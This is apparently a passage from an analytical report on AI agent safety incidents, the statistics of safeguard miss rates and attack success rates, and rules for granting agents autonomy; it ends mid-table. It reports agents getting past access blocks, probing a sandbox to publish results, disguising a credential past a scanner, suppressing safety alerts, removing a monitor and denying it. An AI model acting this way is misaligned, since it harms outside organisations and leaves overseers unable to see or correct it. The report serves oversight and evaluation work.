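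The agents were being tested throughout, but ExploitGym measures whether an agent can exploit a flaw, not whether it will attack other systems to get a better score. OpenAI built a test for that only after the incident, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI had left out those protections in July to measure the models' full ability.

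OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not cover these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June let the run continue.

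### The Australian Medicare portal

In a smaller incident in June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had been given an ordinary request to research public spending on medicines. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Officials knew of no access to anyone's personal Medicare information.

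OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach. The database entry has no information on how OpenAI found out or on any earlier test for this kind of behaviour.

The request contained nothing for a misuse filter to catch, because looking up medicine spending is harmless. The access blocks were the clearest sign of a limit, but the agent treated them as obstacles to get around. Experiments on overreach include many harmless requests, but most take place in simulated environments with no outside organisation to harm. These simulations can measure whether an agent ignores a limit, but not whether people at an affected organisation would notice.

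### Cases that OpenAI has published

OpenAI began publishing reports of such incidents under a new disclosure framework in September 2026. The first six appeared that month (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the incidents involved unreleased models in training or evaluation, and that the behaviour included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online.

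By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company took months to discover and disclose two of the newest cases, both of which it rated critical.

A few days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened the systems that monitor them. In the first, a researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from staff feedback in Slack, a workplace messaging service, and told it not to post anything there while searching. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the agent at first decided, correctly, that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. It then reversed that decision and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but no person received an alert.

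In the second case, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the existing tools. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the work to a subagent, it weakened that instruction, saying to keep the monitor as appropriate to the reference version. Both agents then took the weaker wording as permission to remove the monitor. The first agent reported that the work was complete without mentioning the monitor, and when the user asked directly, it denied removing the monitor.

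These failures differ from those in AmPermBench, where nobody had stated the limit that the agents crossed. In the first case, the agent stretched a narrow instruction to cover something the researcher had not mentioned. The second agent had a clear rule but failed to pass it on with the work. Stating the scope of a task helps only if agents include it in each handover and apply it as the user meant.

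According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the first case happened on 3 October and the second was discovered on 6 October. No automatic system stopped either run, and neither case received the severity rating that alerts OpenAI's security team immediately. OpenAI has also seen several cases of an agent starting a new deployment with monitoring turned off.

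OpenAI already required Auto-review for all internal use of Codex and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. OpenAI has now given Auto-review specific instructions about monitoring. According to the newsletter thezvi, the company had also paused internal use of a model because of its behaviour while it built new safeguards.

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it reported that the model never cheated (a score of 0.0%) on very difficult tasks under conditions like those of the Hugging Face incident, according to Transformer. The October case is consistent with that result, because the agent that removed the monitor was not cheating on a hard problem. But a perfect score on a test based on one incident did little to help predict the next. OpenAI is now developing tests to find out whether its models tend to evade monitoring in particular or simply fail to understand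 why it matters. The company suggests that the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from several companies in which an agent clearly and deliberately acted against its user's intentions. It listed 44 by June 2026. It leaves out honest mistakes, such as an agent deleting a colleague's branches because it thought they were the user's.

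METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the limits of the task, and the highest covers resisting an active investigation or a shutdown attempt. A model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

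Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

That conclusion is based on incidents that someone caught. The catalogue would not include an agent that hid its actions completely, and METR accepts that it cannot rule out much more severe cases. Later events also went further than those in the catalogue. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined from the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. The suppressed alerts and the removed monitor followed in October.

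The mix of incidents also depends heavily on who publishes. METR took 18 from its own capability evaluations, picking the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them Anthropic's reports on its models. Companies shared the other two anonymously. The simpler explanation for Anthropic's large share is that it publishes more detail, but its agents could also misbehave more often.

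### Possible failures and unknown rates

One well-documented incident proves that a failure is possible. The Astra case showed in October 2026 that a company cannot safely assume an agent doing routine engineering work will leave its monitor alone. Testers can also turn an incident into a repeatable test, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

Incident reports can't establish how often agents fail, because some failures go unnoticed, companies keep others private, and the reports don't count the occasions on which a failure could have occurred. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki about coding, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this because it resembled incidents it had already shared. Leaving out similar incidents may be a sensible way to avoid repetition,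 but a failure rate would have to include them.

For the same reason, a rising number of reports does not prove that agents are getting worse. Most of the 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October dated from May or June, so the total grew that autumn largely because OpenAI disclosed earlier cases.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls on its public service were irreversible, or about 8,000, but it did not report how many caused harm. Dividing OpenAI's published incidents by Anthropic's tool calls would not give a useful incident rate, because the two counts cover different agents doing different work.

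Incident reports also often provide weak evidence about causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need activity logs, details of the system and its tools, and the agent's reasoning where it exists. Public databases usually lack this information because contributing is voluntary and the material can be sensitive. For the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but there were so many that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The public account of the PocketOS incident depends largely on the founder and on what the agent wrote about itself.

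Even the basic label on an incident can be wrong. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to write its entries, classes the PocketOS deletion as an incident that caused harm. Its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* classes the OpenAI escapes as a hazard that has not yet caused harm, although it mentions breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal. A count of harmful incidents based on these labels would leave out those breaches.

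## What a measured rate allows one to infer

Unlike incident reports, tests produce failure rates. To use a failure rate, a company has to infer from a limited set of test cases how often failures will occur in its own agents' future work, and a single percentage usually doesn't show how uncertain that inference is.

### Small samples

Anthropic's permission checker missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, or about 9 of them. A different 52 cases from the same source would probably have given a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For 9 misses in 52, the interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the checker's true miss rate could plausibly be as low as one case in eleven or as high as nearly one in three.

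Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. Measuring a 17% miss rate to within two percentage points either way would take about 1,350. Real cases are scarce because, as Anthropic notes, an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to record it. Synthetic cases are easier to make. The checker missed 57 of 1,000 synthetic examples of data leaks, which gives a narrower interval of about 4% to 7%, but this result doesn't cover overreach.

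The interval also accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic's 52 cases left out any overreach that nobody noticed, and if the checker misses unnoticed cases more often, its true miss rate could be above 30%.

### No successes in 720 attempts

In the Trajectory Labs test, none of the 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, but the true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

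upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%.

However, the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. Runs of the same scenario share a task, so an agent that resists once will probably resist again. In the extreme case, each scenario either always works or never works, and the nine repeats add no information. With only 72 independent results, the bound rises to about 4%. Combining the results for the three Claude models would give 2,160 attempts but still only 72 scenarios.

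The truth probably lies between these extremes. A standard correction from survey statistics is:

effective sample = attempts ÷ (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If *r* were 0.5, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound would be 2.3%. Nobody can estimate *r* from a test in which every attempt failed, so 4% is the cautious figure.

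Clustering also affects the comparison with Codex. The 42 successful attacks on its Auto-review setting could have come from as few as five scenarios. In that case, the gap between the two products would be only borderline evidence of a real difference, whereas the evidence would be very strong if the successes were spread over 30 scenarios.

A count of zero also ignores how close the failed attempts came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating each test query's chance of producing a harmful answer, even if that chance is tiny. They then extend the trend in the ten highest chances to a larger number of queries.

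Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-32,000 chance. These chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4.5, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplied the exponent by 0.75. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in queries does the same. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a chance of about one in 2,400, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 340.

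When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for a developer to learn that a rare failure will probably appear after release, but too rough for choosing between two similar products.

### Repeated attempts

If an attack has a 0.5% chance of success each time and an attacker makes *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

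1 − (1 − 0.005)^*k*

For 1,000 attempts this is 99.3%. An attack success rate that looks negligible therefore gives little protection against someone who can keep trying unnoticed.

The formula fails when 0.5% is an average over scenarios with different success rates. The table gives the average chance of at least one success in a scenario for three hypothetical systems, all with the same success rate on a single attempt.

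| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario: 0.5% per attempt | Half the scenarios: 1%; the rest: never | One scenario in 200: always; the rest: never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 31.7% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 50.0% | 0.5% |

In the last system, repeated attempts do not help the attacker in 199 of 200 scenarios. But a company whose agent works in the remaining scenario has no protection, and it could not tell this from the 0.5% average.

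In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, 0.54% of attacks succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen. With 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, the formula predicts at least one success in about nine scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where the success rate was nearly 8%. In the coding test, the overall rate was almost the same (0.56%), but attacks succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios rather than the 27 the formula predicts.

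The share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success can move in opposite directions. For Claude Mythos 5, when an extra filter was added in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes may be due to chance.

Jailbreak tests show the same unevenness. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated attempts at 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of that chance over all requests fell much more slowly because a few requests were extremely hard to break. The exception was a small Llama model that had no very hard requests to slow the fall, since the attacks broke it on every request.

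A tester who can afford 100 attempts per request can use this pattern to estimate the result of 1,000. The method in Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, is to fit a curve to the differences between requests, which yields:

share unbroken after *N* attempts ≈ share unbroken after *n* attempts × (*n* ÷ *N*)^α

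The number α is small when many requests are nearly impossible to break. If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will survive 1,000. Treating every request as equally hard would predict that almost none survive. In the researchers' tests, the average error in predicting the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that which of two attacks is stronger can depend on the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on a single attempt but stronger after 15.

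### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each test must measure its quantity accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear breach of the first condition in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first was allowed 392 responses per request and the second only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. They also sent an old Llama model unaltered harmful requests, 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers more random. This alone succeeded on 83% of requests, close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak,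 although the two studies used different judges.

The second condition fails when the judge makes mistakes. The rate a test reports is:

reported rate = true rate × share of successes the judge counts + (1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly counts

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look much safer than the other. Suppose half the attacks on each system succeed. If the judge labels 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes on the first system, the reported rate is 60%. If it labels 76% and 16% as successes on the second, the reported rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems.

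Judging errors matter most when the true attack success rate is low. The judge for FAR.AI's leaderboard wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real ones. With that judge, a system with a true rate of 0.5% would appear to have a rate of about 2.7%, mostly because of failed attacks counted as successes. Tests that report rates well below 1% therefore need a more reliable check, such as a program that verifies whether the agent took the harmful action.

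The choice of attacker can also bias a comparison between systems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt injection test that replayed 85 recorded agent sessions on different models. The report advises caution in comparing the models because the attacking program had trained against Claude. That program may be better at finding Claude's weaknesses than those of other models, which would make the others look safer than they are.

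### From a miss rate to expected harm

Neither a miss rate nor an attack success rate measures damage. For a permission checker, the link to damage is:

expected harm = number of actions × share that are dangerous × miss rate × average harm per missed action

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 actions an agent proposes are dangerous. A reviewer who misses 86.4% of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, would let through 8.6 of them on average. A checker that misses 11%, as auto mode did on the same commands, would let through 1.1. If each missed action costs $5,000 to repair, the expected cost is about $43,000 with the reviewer and $5,500 with the checker.

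The checker's advantage depends on the agent doing similar work under the checker as under the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate is about 7.9 times the checker's, so the advantage would disappear if the agent attempted roughly eight times as many dangerous actions under the checker. More output alone is unlikely to cause such an increase. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes. If dangerous actions rose in proportion, 12.5 would occur and about 1.4 would get through. A change in the kind of work is a greater risk, because a company that trusted the checker enough to give the agent access to live systems could increase both the number of dangerous actions and the harm from each.

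If the misses are independent, an average of 1.1 misses in ten dangerous actions means a 31% chance that the checker stops all ten and a 69% chance that at least one gets through. For harm that a company could not survive even once, the chance of at least one miss matters more than the average.

Average harm can mislead in a similar way. Suppose nine of the ten dangerous actions would cost $100 each and the tenth would cost $100,000. A checker that misses one of the ten has a 10% miss rate whichever one it misses. If it usually stops the $100,000 action, expected harm is far below what the formula gives with the average cost of all ten. A company with such uneven risks should calculate expected harm separately for each kind of action and add the results.

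The share of actions that are dangerous is often the least certain figure. A company can try to estimate it from the checker's own records:

share dangerous = (block rate − false-block rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-block rate)

Suppose a checker blocks 0.5% of all actions, with a false-block rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. From these rates, one can estimate that about 12 in 10,000 actions are dangerous. If the false-block rate were 0.45%, the estimate would fall to six. When most blocks are false, a small error in the false-block rate can double or halve the estimate. Someone has to read a sample of the blocked and allowed actions to get a better one.

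Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards is also risky. In Anthropic's study, 10.4% of commands got past both the testers and the checker, slightly more than the 9.5% expected if their errors were independent. The underestimate could be much larger for two safeguards built on similar models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that models from the same developer tended to fall for the same attacks.

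### Five miss rates for one checker

The expected-harm formula needs one miss rate, but Anthropic and outside researchers have published very different figures for Claude Code's checker. The table compares five of them.

| Miss rate | 95% interval | Actions that should have been blocked | Basis for the label | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 9% to 30% | 52 real cases of overreach | Staff refused the action or someone flagged it later | March |
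| 81% | 74% to 87% | 142 actions on ambiguous requests, including file edits that skip the checker | A model compared each action with a list of permitted targets | April |
| 11% | 9% to 13% | 1,053 plainly dangerous commands | Chosen as dangerous in advance | August |
| 7% | Number of attacks not published | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's fixes | Built as attacks | August |
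| 54% | 35% to 72% | 24 actions on the same ambiguous requests, all seen by the checker | Direct comparison with the permitted targets | November |

Anthropic's own figures of 17%, 11% and 7% each come from a different set of cases, so they don't establish a steady improvement. The only before-and-after comparison on the same attacks is Apollo's, in which the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Most of the variation in these rates comes from how much the right decision depends on what the user meant. The user's intent matters little for synthetic attacks and plainly dangerous commands, more for real overreach, and most for the deliberately unclear requests in AmPermBench, which produced the two highest rates.

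The choice of denominator explains part of the gap between 81% and 54%. Ji and colleagues included file edits that skip the checker, which raised the miss rate to 92.9% on tasks that involved clearing out stored files. Yang and colleagues counted only reviewed actions, and on that basis the April figure would be 70%.

The remaining gap, between 70% and 54%, is weak evidence that the checker improved. With only 91 and 24 unsafe actions, a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The two teams also used different agents and labels. Across repeated runs on the same 24 actions, the November figure ranged from 42% to 67%.

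Even the 11% figure may be less certain than its interval suggests, because Anthropic does not report how many different commands the 1,053 tests used. If the commands came from a short list, the results would be clustered in the same way as those of the 720 prompt injections.

False-block rates vary at least as much. Anthropic measured 0.4% on its staff's ordinary actions. Yang's team measured 37% on the ambiguous requests and about 12% on banking and office tasks that contained prompt injections, counting only legitimate actions that reached the checker.

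A company should therefore use the rate whose cases most resemble its own, or combine several. Suppose eight of the ten dangerous actions are plainly dangerous and two come from ambiguous requests. If the checker misses 11% of the first kind and 81% of the second, it will miss 8 × 0.11 + 2 × 0.81, or 2.5, actions on average, almost two-thirds of them from ambiguous requests. In this example, clearer requests would prevent more harm than a checker better at catching obvious dangers.

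### New attacks and changed models

All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the ones in the test. A confidence interval describes what would happen if testers drew more cases from the same source. A new kind of attack comes from a different source, so the interval does not apply to it, however many cases the test contained.

Running thousands more of the public benchmark's attacks against Spotlighting, one of the defences that Nasr's team broke, would have produced a narrow interval around a success rate of about 1%. That interval would not have predicted the success rate of the adapted attacks, which nearly always succeeded. Willison (2026) makes the same point about 6,000 failed prompt injections, which he says provide no guarantee against "someone with a more sophisticated approach". By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, 6,000 independent failures limit the success rate of similar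 attempts to 0.05%, but this limit does not apply to more sophisticated attacks.

Forecasting methods have the same limit. Jones and colleagues tested larger numbers of queries from the same source, and warn that real attackers may adapt and that users may put models to new uses. The curve from Feng, Liu and colleagues describes one combination of attack, model and judge, and testers must refit it when any of the three changes.

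The products also change quickly. The Trajectory Labs test in July 2026 used version 2.1.205 of Claude Code and version 0.144.5 of Codex. Yang's team, which published in November, tested versions 2.1.311 and 0.164.0. Anthropic had also moved its checker to a newer model since publishing the 17% figure in March.

A measured rate can no longer apply after a single setting changes. In Anthropic's coding test, turning off Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate from 7.0% to 17.4%. In the browsing test, the same change lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8%. The coding result would not have predicted the browsing result, so a company that changes a model, a setting or the kind of work its agents do needs to run the test again.

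## Rules for deciding what an agent may do alone

A company that has reliably measured how often a safeguard fails still needs a rule for deciding how much an agent may do without asking. A permission checker that misses 11% of dangerous commands is a clear improvement on a person who misses 86%, but 11% is far too high if a single miss would destroy the only copy of a database.

Developers and researchers have used or proposed four rules for deciding what an agent may do alone. A company can compare the agent's automated check with what users do now. It can set a fixed threshold and have an outside body confirm that the agent meets it. It can limit what the agent can reach, whatever the test results. It can also reserve irreversible and high-stakes actions for people. Anthropic and OpenAI both combine several of these rules.

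### Comparison with what users do now

Anthropic relied mainly on this comparison when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". In its announcement on 7 August 2026, Anthropic cited its own red-teaming, the outside tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, the study of 1,053 paid testers, and the flagged sessions from real use. It concluded that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure.

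Only the tester study and the flagged sessions have published figures on how people performed. The two outside tests don't, so they are evidence that auto mode resists attacks, but not that it does so better than a person would.

Anthropic made auto mode the default in stages. From 14 August, new sessions on its plans for individuals and teams started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. Auto mode stayed opt-in for Enterprise customers and for anyone using Claude through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change, and planned to switch these customers the following month. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their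 default changed.

This order makes some sense under the rule, because a large company with its own security staff may review actions better than the average user. But it also means Anthropic started by switching the people least able to run their own tests.

The best argument for the comparison is that it measures the checker against what people would otherwise rely on. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with no checks, and most testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Waiting for a near-perfect checker would have left many people with a weaker safeguard.

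The main objection is that the standard is low and can fall further. A checker that caught only 20% of the testers' dangerous commands would still have beaten the testers, who caught 13.6%. If people pay less attention once a checker handles most of the prompts, the next checker will have an even lower catch rate to beat. Careful reviewers also catch more than the average, so they may lose protection if they switch to a checker that only beats the average.

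Sometimes there is no current practice to compare with. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, whose agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes. Nobody would have sat up all night approving its commands, so the realistic alternative was not to run it. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The agent may attempt more dangerous actions in that extra time, which would add to the expected harm, but a comparison of miss rates on the same commands doesn't count them.

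Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, because auto mode relies on classifiers and cannot eliminate risk. The evidence fits this advice, because the testers were answering one prompt after another, and an engineer checking a single important change is likely to be more careful. One engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode whenever a session touches live infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. Even Vorwerck's article, which promotes auto mode, describes satisfied customers making such exceptions.

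### A fixed threshold and an outside certificate

A fixed threshold stays the same even when users become careless. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as AISI, METR or a private company, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would supply a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case.

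An autonomy case is structured like a safety case, such as AISI's example for misuse, but its conclusion is narrower. For example, a developer could use one to argue that an agent will consult its user, and then use that conclusion to support a broader argument that the agent is safe.

Feng and colleagues suggest using an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. Testers first run the agent with no help. If its success rate is below a threshold, *T*, they repeat the tasks with more and more help from a user until it reaches *T*. Suppose *T* is 90%, and an agent completes 70% of tasks alone, 84% when the user only approves or rejects its actions, and 93% when the user also gives advice. The agent would be rated at the consultant level.

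This threshold measures task success, not bypasses, so an agent that completed 95% of its tasks alone would reach the observer level even if it deleted a colleague's branches while doing them. The procedure also makes the level depend on capability, which Feng and colleagues otherwise want to keep separate from autonomy. They present the procedure as an early idea.

A certifier could instead set a maximum miss rate, but it would need many test cases. To show with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions, the certifier would need to test it on about 300 independent ones and find no misses. If the checker missed one, the certifier would need about 470 cases. The choice of cases matters even more. Published miss rates for Claude Code's checker range from 7% to 81%, so it could meet a 20% limit on one test and fail on another.

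Certificates would also expire quickly, because under the proposal a change to the model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate them. A minor update would get a faster review, but changing a single setting can sharply raise the success rate of attacks, so it can be hard to tell which updates are minor.

A certificate would still help a company that cannot run such tests. Private tests are harder for a developer to tune against, and a business that combines agents from several developers could see how much supervision each agent needs.

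### Limits on what the agent can reach

Companies can also restrict an agent's access without first measuring how often it fails. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the premise that nobody can yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Until someone can, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
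- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to validate them.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with hidden instructions to forward the user's private inbox. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with no real data. It could also send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can change which of the properties it has during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

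Meta's rule doesn't depend on an attack success rate, which is an advantage because Nasr's team broke defences that had looked nearly perfect in earlier tests. Under the rule, an attacker who hijacks the model should still lack either something valuable to steal or a way to get it out.

But the rule addresses only prompt injection, and Meta warns that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Meta accepts a coding agent that can change live systems with few interruptions, provided it reads only trusted content. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database appears to have fitted that description, since none of the accounts mentions hostile content. Meta also accepts a research assistant that browses the web without access to private data. The agent that entered non-public parts of the Australian Medicare service was also doing web research, and it harmed an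 outside organisation.

Limits on access also make agents less useful, as Zhu and colleagues found when they cut off the network. Meta concedes that some popular uses, such as background processes that nobody wants to supervise, will be hard to fit into the rule. It hopes that oversight agents will eventually be able to give the necessary approval, but in October 2025 it still described this as a subject for research.

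Someone also has to test the limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to place harmful instructions inside otherwise useful content, trace them to the system they target, and confirm that a control there prevents the damage. It also recommends finding an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. A company can estimate this from the agent's permissions without knowing how often the agent errs.

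### Actions kept for people

Some failures are so serious that no realistic miss rate is low enough. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It also recommends requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and for anything else the user wants to approve.

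This rule need not produce many prompts. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls on its public service were irreversible. At that rate, a session with 1,000 tool calls would produce about eight prompts, few enough for a person to read properly.

People do not always review carefully, even when they get few prompts. Yan's participants still approved about 40% of the overreach with only 18 actions to review. IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short and clear, training people to recognise common failures, and regularly auditing whether their reviews still work. A company could audit reviews by inserting harmless test prompts that describe dangerous actions, much as Anthropic did in its study.

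Deciding which actions to reserve for humans is also difficult. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount are within its limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A rule based on the size of the payment would allow the renewal. Similarly, a rule that reserves irreversible actions could miss the risk of reading data, which changes nothing but can lead to a disclosure that the company cannot undo.

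Companies often combine reserved actions with limits on access. OpenAI (2026) runs Codex internally in a sandbox that staff cannot turn off. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Common harmless commands run freely, even outside the sandbox. Auto-review can approve low-risk requests, as well as high-risk ones that the user has clearly authorised. Anthropic's auto mode reserves some actions more strictly. Its checker is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

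Some customers add their own restrictions. Vorwerck reports that a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Nuro engineer who leaves agents running overnight still checks any code review an agent writes on his behalf before it goes out.

### OpenAI's pause and restoration

In 2026, OpenAI had to withdraw autonomy it had granted to an internal model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company, where it failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured.

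In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results to the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a credential, and the model disguised it to get it through. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

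OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and trained the model to retain instructions during long runs. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, not just the latest one, and can pause a session and alert the user. It also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. It then restored limited access. On 20 July, several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

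OpenAI published little evidence to support restoring access. It gave no miss rate, number of reruns or threshold for success. The reruns covered known failures, so they have the same weakness as a fixed set of attacks, and OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same misaligned action again. The severity ratings are also questionable. One "low-severity" miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before running, but might have done real damage if it had run.

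The weeks of limited use are better evidence, because they could reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. Limiting access also reduced the damage a new failure could do. That is the strongest argument for expanding autonomy gradually, whichever rule a company uses.

However, good behaviour in one setting does not justify autonomy in another. OpenAI published its account just as it was linking the breach of Hugging Face to agents in its own hacking tests. Its misbehaviour monitors did not cover those tests.

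### Levels that an agent can earn and lose

OpenAI paused and restored access case by case. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose making such changes routine. Their ladder for coding agents has five levels, and an agent must meet an "evidence gate" before it moves up. An agent has a separate level for each class of task, so it could work alone on tests and still need approval for database changes.

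| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Suggest | Propose code that a person applies | None |
| L1: Assisted edit | Edit files with a person's approval | An accurate record of which edits took effect, and a report of how often work comes back unchecked |
| L2: Verified edit | Edit and return work without approval at each step | Proof for every claim of completion, or a flag where proof is missing; an acceptable rate of unchecked work; no leaked secrets |
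| L3: Multi-agent autonomy | Run several agents that build on each other's work | A record of who produced each file version; proof for at least 95% of completion claims on a reference set of tasks |
| L4: Unattended delivery | Merge and release code within a policy | Signed records, results checked against known correct answers, a log that can be replayed, and automatic demotion |

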